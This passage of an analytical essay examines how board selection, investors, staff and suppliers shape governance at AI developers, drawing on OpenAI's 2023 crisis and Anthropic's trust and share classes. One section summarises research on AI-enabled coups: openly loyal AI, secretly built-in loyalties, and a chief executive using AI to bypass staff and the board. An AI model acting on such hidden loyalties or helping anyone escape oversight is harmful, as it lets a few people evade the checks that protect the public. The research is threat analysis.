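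There is better evidence about a related problem, chief executives' influence over who joins the board. Coles and colleagues call a director "co-opted" if she joined after the current chief executive took office. They measured co-option in the roughly 1,500 American companies in the main S&P indices from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. The independent share hardly changed during a chief executive's tenure, while the co-opted share rose steadily as new independent directors replaced old ones.

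The researchers mainly tested whether boards dismiss chief executives after poor stock returns. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so they used a crude measure and counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. They compared each company with itself over time and controlled for the chief executive's years in office and other factors. Their measure of how strongly dismissal depended on returns was 1.33 when co-option was average (47% of the board), 0.48 when it was one standard deviation higher (79%), and 0.09 when every director was co-opted. Chief executives were also paid 7% more, or about $345,000 a year, when co-option was one standard deviation higher.

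The share of independent directors explained almost none of the differences in monitoring. Monitoring tended to be closer when independent directors had joined before the chief executive and weaker when they had joined afterwards.

The result is about how much dismissals depend on performance, not how common they are. In the same regressions, departures that counted as dismissals were more common when co-option was high, perhaps partly because co-option within a company tends to peak just before its chief executive leaves.

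Co-option might also be a symptom of something else, such as a chief executive who is powerful for other reasons. To check, Coles and colleagues used the 2002 exchange rules as a natural experiment. The rules required boards to have an independent majority, and companies that lacked one added new directors to comply. Because these directors joined under the sitting chief executive, a reform intended to strengthen boards increased co-option. In this test, the researchers still found a clear effect on pay, but the effect on dismissals was only weakly significant, and a link between co-option and capital spending was no longer significant.

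Later work has similar findings. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* finds that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives. The gap is larger when a co-opted director sits on the pay committee and when the company is more likely to need the clawback. A bias in favour of the chief executive would produce this pattern. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted directors to takeover defences.

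The measure works poorly for AI developers whose founder is still chief executive, because it counts every director who joined after the founding as co-opted, even one whom an outside trust elected against the founder's wishes. For these companies, knowing who picked each director is more useful than knowing when the director joined.

### The case for shared selection

A chief executive who helps choose the directors may get people who understand the business and whom management trusts. Few people know much about frontier AI, and a founder probably knows many of them. Trust may matter even more, because managers have less reason to hide a failed safety test from a friendly board than from a hostile one, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies.

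*The bright side of co-opted boards* finds that co-opted boards promote innovation. It attributes this to job security and suitable pay contracts rather than better advice. Such security and contracts make managers less afraid that a failed project will end their careers. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes a similar disagreement over pay. Some researchers think a board that ties a chief executive's pay less closely to performance is failing to protect shareholders, while others think it is offering a sensible contract to someone who has to take risks.

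A secure job makes it easier for a chief executive to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but also to release a model despite worrying test results. So shared selection is a reasonable way to choose advisers, but a poor way to choose people who may have to stop the chief executive.

### Who must consent

Larch AI is an imaginary developer with seven board seats. Its founders, one of whom is chief executive, elect three directors. A public-interest trust, which is more cautious about releasing models, elects another three. The seventh director needs the consent of both sides, and Larch describes her as neutral.

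Each side can reject any candidate, so the seventh director will be someone neither side strongly dislikes. She might be unusually fair-minded, or just have no known opinion on the questions that divide them. Their matching vetoes give the two sides equal power over the choice only if an empty seat hurts both equally.

### How long the term lasts, and who can end it

If Larch's seventh director serves one-year terms, she needs both sides' consent every year and has to be careful not to offend either. A single long term would free her from this, though Larch would be stuck with a bad choice for longer.

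A staggered board divides the directors into groups whose terms end in different years. Usually there are three groups with three-year terms. If shareholders elected all of a seven-member board this way, at most three seats would be up for election at one annual meeting, so a challenger who won all of them would still need a second meeting to get a majority. In Delaware, shareholders can remove members of a staggered board before their terms end only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

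Staggering was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections for all directors. KSL reports that Anthropic, by contrast, will stagger its board, dividing it into three groups, once most of the co-founders have left and their special stock is gone. This would protect whichever directors hold the seats when it takes effect. It would slow down investors who want faster releases, but it would equally slow down anyone trying to replace a reckless board.

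The power to remove a director can cancel out a shared power to appoint her. If the founders alone could dismiss Larch's seventh director, the trust's right to consent to her appointment would give it little control, because they could remove her after one unwelcome vote. In Iran, the Guardian Council's clerics formally have six-year terms, but the leader can end those terms at any time. The Council has reversed some disqualifications on his orders.

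Under Delaware's default rule, directors remain in office after their terms expire until someone succeeds them, so a director can stay because nobody can agree on a replacement. If the seventh director usually sides with the founders, they can keep her in office without the trust's renewed consent by rejecting every other candidate.

### Boards that choose their own successors

Many nonprofits have self-perpetuating boards, whose members elect their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do this too, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This is an obvious design for a body meant to protect a mission, since investors can't vote the members out. The drawback is that nobody else can either, so the first members' views may persist long after they have left.

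Suppose five trustees split three to two on an important question. If a minority trustee leaves, the majority can pick a replacement who agrees with it, making the split four to one. If a majority trustee leaves, the remaining four are tied and may not agree on a replacement, unless the departing trustee votes on one before leaving. With one-year terms, the majority can decline to re-elect the other two instead of waiting for them to leave, and within a year all five trustees may agree.

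An overseer can also share members with the body it oversees. Suppose a nonprofit board of seven can reverse the decisions of a company board of seven, and four people sit on both. When those four agree, they have a majority on each board, so the nonprofit will not reverse anything they have just approved. In Tsebelis's terms, the nonprofit is absorbed. When the four disagree, the other members can still affect the outcome.

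Overlap gives an overseer better information, which is one argument for it at OpenAI, where the nonprofit and the for-profit company share directors. Leadership has also overlapped in Iran, where Ahmad Jannati, who has led the Guardian Council since 1992, also chaired the Assembly of Experts until 2024. The Council screens candidates for the Assembly, so he led both the Assembly and the body that decided who could run for it.

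### What happens while a seat is empty

Now suppose Larch's seventh director resigns. If the two sides disagree, the vote is three to three and the motion fails. This benefits the side that prefers what happens when the board does nothing.

| Rule at Larch | Effect of a 3–3 split | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A release needs the board's approval | The model stays unreleased | The trust |
| Management may release a model unless the board forbids it | The release goes ahead | The founders |
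| Dismissing the chief executive needs a majority | The chief executive stays | The founders |
| The chief executive breaks ties | The founders win every disputed vote | The founders |

The vacancy also affects whom the two sides will accept as a replacement. Suppose that every dispute matters equally, that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and that the founders win a share *v* of disputes while the seat is empty. A candidate who would side with the founders in a share *s* of disputes is better for them than a vacancy only if *s* is greater than *v*, and better for the trust only if *s* is less than *v*. No candidate can therefore be better than a vacancy for both sides.

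The two sides will agree on someone only if the vacancy itself hurts them, perhaps because investors dislike a deadlocked board. Suppose each side would give up a share *c* of disputes to fill the seat. Then both will accept any candidate for whom *s* lies between *v* − *c* and *v* + *c*. If most disputes are about releases that need approval, *v* might be 30%. If *c* is 10%, both sides will then accept a candidate who sides with the founders in 20% to 40% of disputes.

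If the chief executive can break ties, *v* rises to 100%, and the founders will accept only a candidate who sides with them at least 90% of the time. The candidate still needs the trust's consent, and Larch can still call her neutral. Before its listing, Anthropic had a vacant trust seat and a chief executive who could break ties, according to loops. Outsiders can at least check a company's charter for a tie-breaking vote.

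The trust's directors can fight back, crudely, by boycotting board meetings. Under Delaware's default rule, a board can act only if the directors present make up a majority of its full number of seats, which at Larch means four directors. While the seventh seat is empty, three directors can prevent any decision by staying away, and a tie-breaking vote does not help without a valid meeting. A boycott could stop a release that needs the board's approval, but not one that management can make on its own. The absent directors might also be sued for neglecting their duties. If the deadlock threatened the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders could not end it, a court could appoint a custodian to cast the deciding vote, and neither side would choose that person.

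## How do money, computing power, staff and information decide outcomes outside the formal rules?

Studying votes, board seats and consent rights would not have been enough to predict what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Investors could not vote the directors out, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over how a nonprofit's board carries out its duties. Four of the six directors agreed to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, which was enough to remove him. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

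Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft of helping them. Many of the exhibits are private messages from the time, which are usually better evidence than later recollections. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the filings are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

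### Five days in November

The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra. On Thursday 16 November they signed the dismissal and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day they told Altman he was dismissed and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned within hours. Murati told Microsoft, the largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

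Microsoft had no vote, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered OpenAI's staff jobs. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file on Monday morning. The company estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues.

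More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join them, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. OpenAI had about 770 employees. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman was returning under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

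The law did not force the directors to give in, since even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three were a majority of the four remaining directors. Early on Monday, Murati had told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote "a Hail Mary".

Whether Microsoft and the staff had a hidden veto depends on whether he was right. His testimony is strong evidence that the danger seemed real to insiders, since he had helped start the dispute, but he was also explaining his own change of mind. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody knows how many employees would have left if the board had held out for a month. I would guess that enough would have gone to cripple the company, because of what Microsoft had offered them.

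### Why the threat was believable

An equal split of $25 billion among 770 people would be about $32 million each. The actual amounts varied widely, but many employees had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

Suppose an employee has shares that will be worth *V* if OpenAI recovers without Altman, and she thinks this has probability *p*. Staying is worth *pV* to her. If Microsoft matches her shares in full, leaving is worth *V*, so she should leave if she has any doubt about OpenAI's future. Without Microsoft, another employer might replace only 30% of the shares, and she should leave only if *p* is below 0.3. Each resignation lowers *p* for everyone who stays, so the threat of mass resignation could have been carried out simply because enough employees believed it would be.

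This leaves out loyalty, friendship and views about safety, all of which may have mattered more to some people than money. But it shows why the staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them were much stronger together than either would have been alone. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work.

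Nadella says he was protecting an investment. He told the jury that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. People Matters reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI. Both statements could be true. Companies ordinarily offer people jobs, and Nadella's offer could make the board's position much worse even if he demanded nothing.

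### Who chose the new directors

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. The first public version of the thread had most of the names blacked out, but GeekWire published them after Nadella testified in May 2026.

| Candidate | Reaction at Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
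| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |

The executives named at least nine other people, none of whom joined. Microsoft apparently had more success keeping people off the board than getting people onto it, though it did not keep Summers off. Nadella said he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also testified that Altman's side had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

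Under the formal rules, the board could have ignored the Microsoft executives, but Altman was unlikely to. When he proposed a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the technology executive Bret Taylor, he asked the executives, "can you guys live with it?" He needed their support to return, and the directors needed him back to keep the staff. Two days earlier, by Altman's account to Murati, he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that another proposed arrangement "doesn't work".

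The outgoing directors did win some concessions: Altman stayed off the new board until 2024, Taylor took charge of an investigation into the dismissal, and D'Angelo provided some continuity. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) relays the argument that Altman selected OpenAI's current board himself, but the messages don't fully support this. They show a three-way negotiation in which Altman and Microsoft each had a say over who would supervise Altman.

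That influence also affected the makeup of OpenAI's new board. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why nobody he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity not to destroy the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that it had worried her that the new directors lacked similar safety experience.

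In May 2026, the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable duties (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

### Dependence on one supplier

Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A supplier in that position rarely has to make threats, because the customer will ask what the supplier wants.

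Murati said in her deposition that in 2022 the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. She said Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see this before making its next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Because Murati was relaying Altman's account of Microsoft's wishes, her testimony is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed than of what Microsoft required. In January 2023, as OpenAI prepared to charge for ChatGPT, Altman asked Nadella whether he had "any preference on when we do it", and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

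Microsoft also had a formal right. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, certain "Major Decisions" needed approval from a majority of the for-profit's limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so its vote alone decided whether the partners approved. The right covered changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft therefore had a hidden veto over these decisions, while OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit governed the company and that Microsoft had no control.

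Microsoft's approval rights under the contract apparently did not cover dismissing the chief executive, so it could not use them to stop the dismissal in November 2023. The rights mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. An investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, and the conversion needed Microsoft's consent. A Microsoft executive testified both that the company had "zero voting rights" and that its approval rights covered the conversion. Microsoft consented in a deal that committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, although Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work.

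Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had taken on "a massive dependency", GeekWire reports. He called hiring Altman's team "definitely not my preferred thing". Doing so would have cost $25 billion, and Microsoft's threat to do it was believable mainly because losing the staff to a competitor would have been worse. OpenAI has since signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon and uses several other providers. Each new supplier makes it less vulnerable to Microsoft, but OpenAI has to pay them all, and a board that slows down a profitable product still has to find the money.

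### What the directors and the staff were told

OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said in his defence that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, though he accepted that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. Microsoft, by contrast, obtained the right in its deals with OpenAI to place 20 of its full-time employees inside the company. An investor without a board seat could therefore be better placed than a director to know what OpenAI was doing.

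McCauley described something close to the withholding of information in Aghion and Tirole's model. She testified that the structure could resist investors only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

So the directors turned to other executives. Murati and Sutskever supplied much of the evidence against Altman, which let the board act but made it dependent on them. The staff did not know that Murati's complaints had contributed to the decision, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling them. Murati has described her concerns as "completely management related". Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

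The board made this worse by explaining so little. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. The directors may have been worried about lawsuits or exposing their sources, but they were asking 770 people to risk a great deal of money on a decision they would not explain. A fuller statement on the Friday might have changed some minds, and would at least have made it easier to tell whether the staff disagreed with the board's reasons or had not heard them.

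### Pressure from a government

Governments can also use contracts as leverage. The US defence department, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, wanted "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts.

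The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a description that did not fit a company openly enforcing its contract terms. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

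On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it, even with good intentions. Anthropic therefore remained excluded, although it had won one case. It has asked the full court to rehear the case it lost, and the government opposed that request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

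Trump and Hegseth announced all of this on social media, so it wasn't hidden. It also wasn't a veto, because Anthropic kept its restrictions and accepted the penalty. But any developer's board that wants to restrict military use now has to expect a similar penalty. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

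The department can also reasonably object that if an army comes to rely on a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks, that unelected maker has a veto over some of the army's decisions. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" losing functions it considered necessary and contractually authorised. That concern is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker reason to tell contractors which models they may use, although the department would answer that contractors' systems are part of its supply chain.

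### The argument about "superstakeholders"

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats pressures like Microsoft's as a basic flaw in how AI developers protect their missions. It starts from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to drop their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy the company and run it more profitably but less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she takes the money. Directors who want to keep control expect this and become less responsible themselves. The obvious remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so.

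According to the chapter, a young AI company cannot pay for scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power entirely in cash, so it pays partly in shares or rights to future profits. Its employees and suppliers then want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also stop the company from functioning. The chapter calls them superstakeholders. It argues that removing shareholders' votes targets the wrong group, because superstakeholders' power never came from votes. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic, in which Google and Amazon have invested heavily.

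The events of November 2023 fit this well, and the trial evidence strengthens the fit. The chapter says it can only speculate about what happened, but it was written before the public could read the messages about the new subsidiary and the $25 billion estimate. Employees also had money at stake. While Altman was gone, outside investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. In February 2024, after his return, a sale went ahead at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

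The argument about shares is less certain. According to the chapter, employees on plain salaries would prefer a stable, less risky company. But in November 2023 reinstating Altman was the quickest way back to stability, so salaried employees might have signed the same letter. Shares probably made the revolt larger and faster without being necessary for it. If so, tying employees' shares to safety goals, as the chapter suggests, might do little in a sudden crisis, when employees are worried about whether the company will exist next month.

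The argument also predicts more reliably that a board will face pressure than that it will be defeated. A superstakeholder can force a board to reverse a decision if it can survive without the board but the board cannot survive without it. Both conditions were close to true for Microsoft, at least for a few days. They would be much less true of a supplier that provides a quarter of a developer's computing power and would lose a large customer by withdrawing it.

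### Is a staff revolt a legitimate check?

The employees might reply that they were the check on four directors who answered to no voters, had made a drastic decision and would not explain it. The people who knew the company best thought the decision was a mistake, and they threatened to leave, as any employee may. By Valenzuela's standard for reserved domains this looks fairly innocent, because the staff were bargaining with their own labor and threatened nobody with force. A board that cannot persuade even 5% of its employees should also at least consider whether it has made an error.

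Staff pressure can also favour caution. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Anyone who wants AI developers to be careful would probably regret losing this kind of resistance.

But employees make a poor substitute for an independent board. OpenAI's staff each had, on average, tens of millions of dollars at stake, and they had mostly heard one side of the story. Colleagues could see who signed the letter, so anyone who privately agreed with the board would have needed some courage not to sign. The staff also had no duty to the public, whom OpenAI's mission was supposed to benefit.

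Management can also change who the staff are. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Later that year it dissolved the team Campbell worked on. She could have looked for another job there but saw no opening for the work she cared about, so she left. Management may have had ordinary reasons for both decisions, but the effect resembles co-option on a board, because people who would object to a decision gradually leave and the chief executive's hires replace them.

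I think the employees' revolt was a legitimate use of their freedom and also, very probably, part of a hidden veto. The public had heard that a nonprofit board had final authority at OpenAI. A more accurate account would have added that the board could not sustain a decision that nearly all the staff and the main supplier opposed. People who found that limit reassuring could then have said so.

### Leaders who no longer need their staff

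All of this assumes that a developer needs its employees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens to power when leaders can use AI instead of people. It focuses mainly on the takeover of a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and enough refusals can bring a leader down. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group or one person could act without persuading anyone else.

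The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that other people then use and trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities, such as planning or hacking, that no opponent can match. The paper identifies heads of AI companies as one source of this risk, partly because they would have these systems first.

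Applied to a company, the argument means that a chief executive with enough capable AI could ignore a letter from 750 employees, because the work would go on without them. Fewer people would also know what the company is doing, so fewer could warn the board or the public.

The argument can also, oddly, favour boards. If AI had been able to do the staff's work in November 2023, the directors could have let everyone leave for Microsoft and kept OpenAI running. Replacing staff removes their leverage over whoever controls the AI systems, which could be the board or the chief executive. It is more likely to be the chief executive, who runs the company every day and appoints the people who manage access to its models and computers. A board that dismissed him would need to be sure that the systems took instructions from someone else by the end of that day. It would also still need computing power,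 so a supplier like Microsoft would keep its leverage and might gain more.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, but this doesn't mean that most of their engineers are already dispensable. People still decide what to build, check whether results are right and deal with problems that the models handle badly. If AI does 90% of a job and the remaining 10% is essential, the people who do that 10% can still stop the job by walking out. They may even have more leverage than before, since each of them now directs far more work.

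Staff can lose power even if AI replaces only some of them. Suppose a company once needed 500 of its 770 employees to keep operating, and AI reduces this to 50. A chief executive facing a revolt would once have had to keep most of the company on his side. Now he can let 700 people go, as long as the right 50 stay, and he can choose those 50 in advance and pay them extremely well. The smallest number of people who could keep the company's models running and improving if everyone else left would measure this better than the share of code that AI writes, but no developer publishes that number.

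## Who can decide or block what at Anthropic?

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they had built a different structure, in which an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), helps choose the directors but does not run the company. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "The LTBT could not remove the CEO or President."

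Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), said that stability was a key aim of the design, but that she could still imagine something like Altman's dismissal happening there. A trust that elects most of a board can elect people who will dismiss the chief executive. By most accounts, the LTBT now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it may be able to choose only three of them freely.

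### Why Anthropic created a trust

Stockholders can normally replace directors of a public benefit corporation who give up too much profit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents Anthropic's trust as a remedy. Anthropic wanted directors to have the right accountability and incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company, so the trust elects some of the directors instead of the stockholders doing so.

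Anthropic amended its charter in 2023, at the close of a funding round, to create Class T stock, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They also have a less-discussed right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect Anthropic's business or organisation.

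Anthropic's trustees have a right to notice that would have helped OpenAI's former directors, who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But the right doesn't require the trustees' consent to a decision. They can object, and if that fails they can replace directors, but that may take too long to stop the decision.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Only one of the five original trustees, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of his employer, the RAND Corporation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left four months later for a US government post. The other two, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms when Cuéllar, a former California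 judge, joined early in 2026.

The physicist Christopher Stubbs took one of two vacant places on the trust in October, joining Shah, national security expert Richard Fontaine and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, citing Fortune. All are distinguished, but none has made a career in AI safety, as Christiano had. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This might be fine if the trustees only need to recognise a good director, but it would be a handicap if they had to judge for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release.

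### Three years to a majority

The original plan let the trust elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic met fundraising milestones. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The trust gained rights to elect directors faster than it used them. It could elect one director by December 2023, but its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined only in 2024. Stockholders had elected the three other board members at that point: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust appointed a second director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Its directors became a majority in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug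 company Novartis, was joining a board that had grown to seven.

Critics complained that the trust was behind schedule. Defenders answered that the charter only set the dates from which the trust could elect directors, and that it was sensible to take a few months to find the right person. A careful search is better than a bad appointment, but while a seat is empty, the director the trust would have chosen can't vote. The trust was also short of trustees for much of this period.

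It was unclear which directors made up the majority. Three of them were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Outsiders disagreed about whether the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official whose appointment Anthropic had announced in February, or Daniela Amodei, the company's president. If the majority depended on Amodei, it would be a much weaker check on management.

Then Kreps left on 22 May, leaving six directors. If stockholders had elected three of them and the trust three, the two groups could now tie, and the chief executive had a tie-breaking vote. Until the trust elected someone to the empty seat, which it had the power to do, its directors could all have opposed a decision and still lost. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the trust's directors had lost their majority within weeks of the public announcement that they had one.

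### Five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes. This table draws on thezvi and on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any claim on profits? |
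|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
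| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Google and Amazon cannot vote their large stakes, which are Class N stock. If they sold shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally turn into Class A, and the buyer could vote them. Each employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock the employee has pledged to charity, and Class E ends when Class F does.

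The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which the company filed confidentially, did not include the founders' share, Class F, so only the trust had special power over the board. A later draft added Class F. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts that Anthropic published.

The obvious reason for Class F is that the founders own too little stock to control the company without it. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without Class F, investors could have outvoted the founders on every seat that the trust does not fill. Anthropic's stated reason is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder has pledged to give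 away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg points out that they can do this without losing any of the 50.1%. With ordinary supervoting shares, they would have lost control by giving away that much equity.

Anthropic tells investors that no public company offers a direct precedent for the structure. It also warns that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays CNBC. The founders' voting power does not shrink if Anthropic issues more shares or the founders sell theirs.

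### Any four founders

Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F vote. Four people can therefore decide any general stockholder matter, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him, which is a better safeguard than at SpaceX, where Musk controls the outcome alone. How much it protects depends on how often the founders disagree. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, some of them have known each other for more than a decade, and two are siblings.

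If the founders can't agree, Class F votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so the Class A stockholders decide the matter. This should never happen with seven founders voting yes or no, but it could if one left and the other six split three to three. The tie-breaker is sensible, but it gives three founders who expect those stockholders to agree with them a reason not to compromise.

Class F has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. If the LLC keeps deciding by simple majority, two of its last three members could still control 50.1% of the votes. After Class F ends, the trust keeps its seats and ordinary stockholders elect the other directors, with staggered terms to slow any takeover.

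The next table applies these rules to some important decisions. It assumes that all seven seats are filled and that the charter sets no higher threshold.

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the directors outside Class T | Four founders | Four founders |
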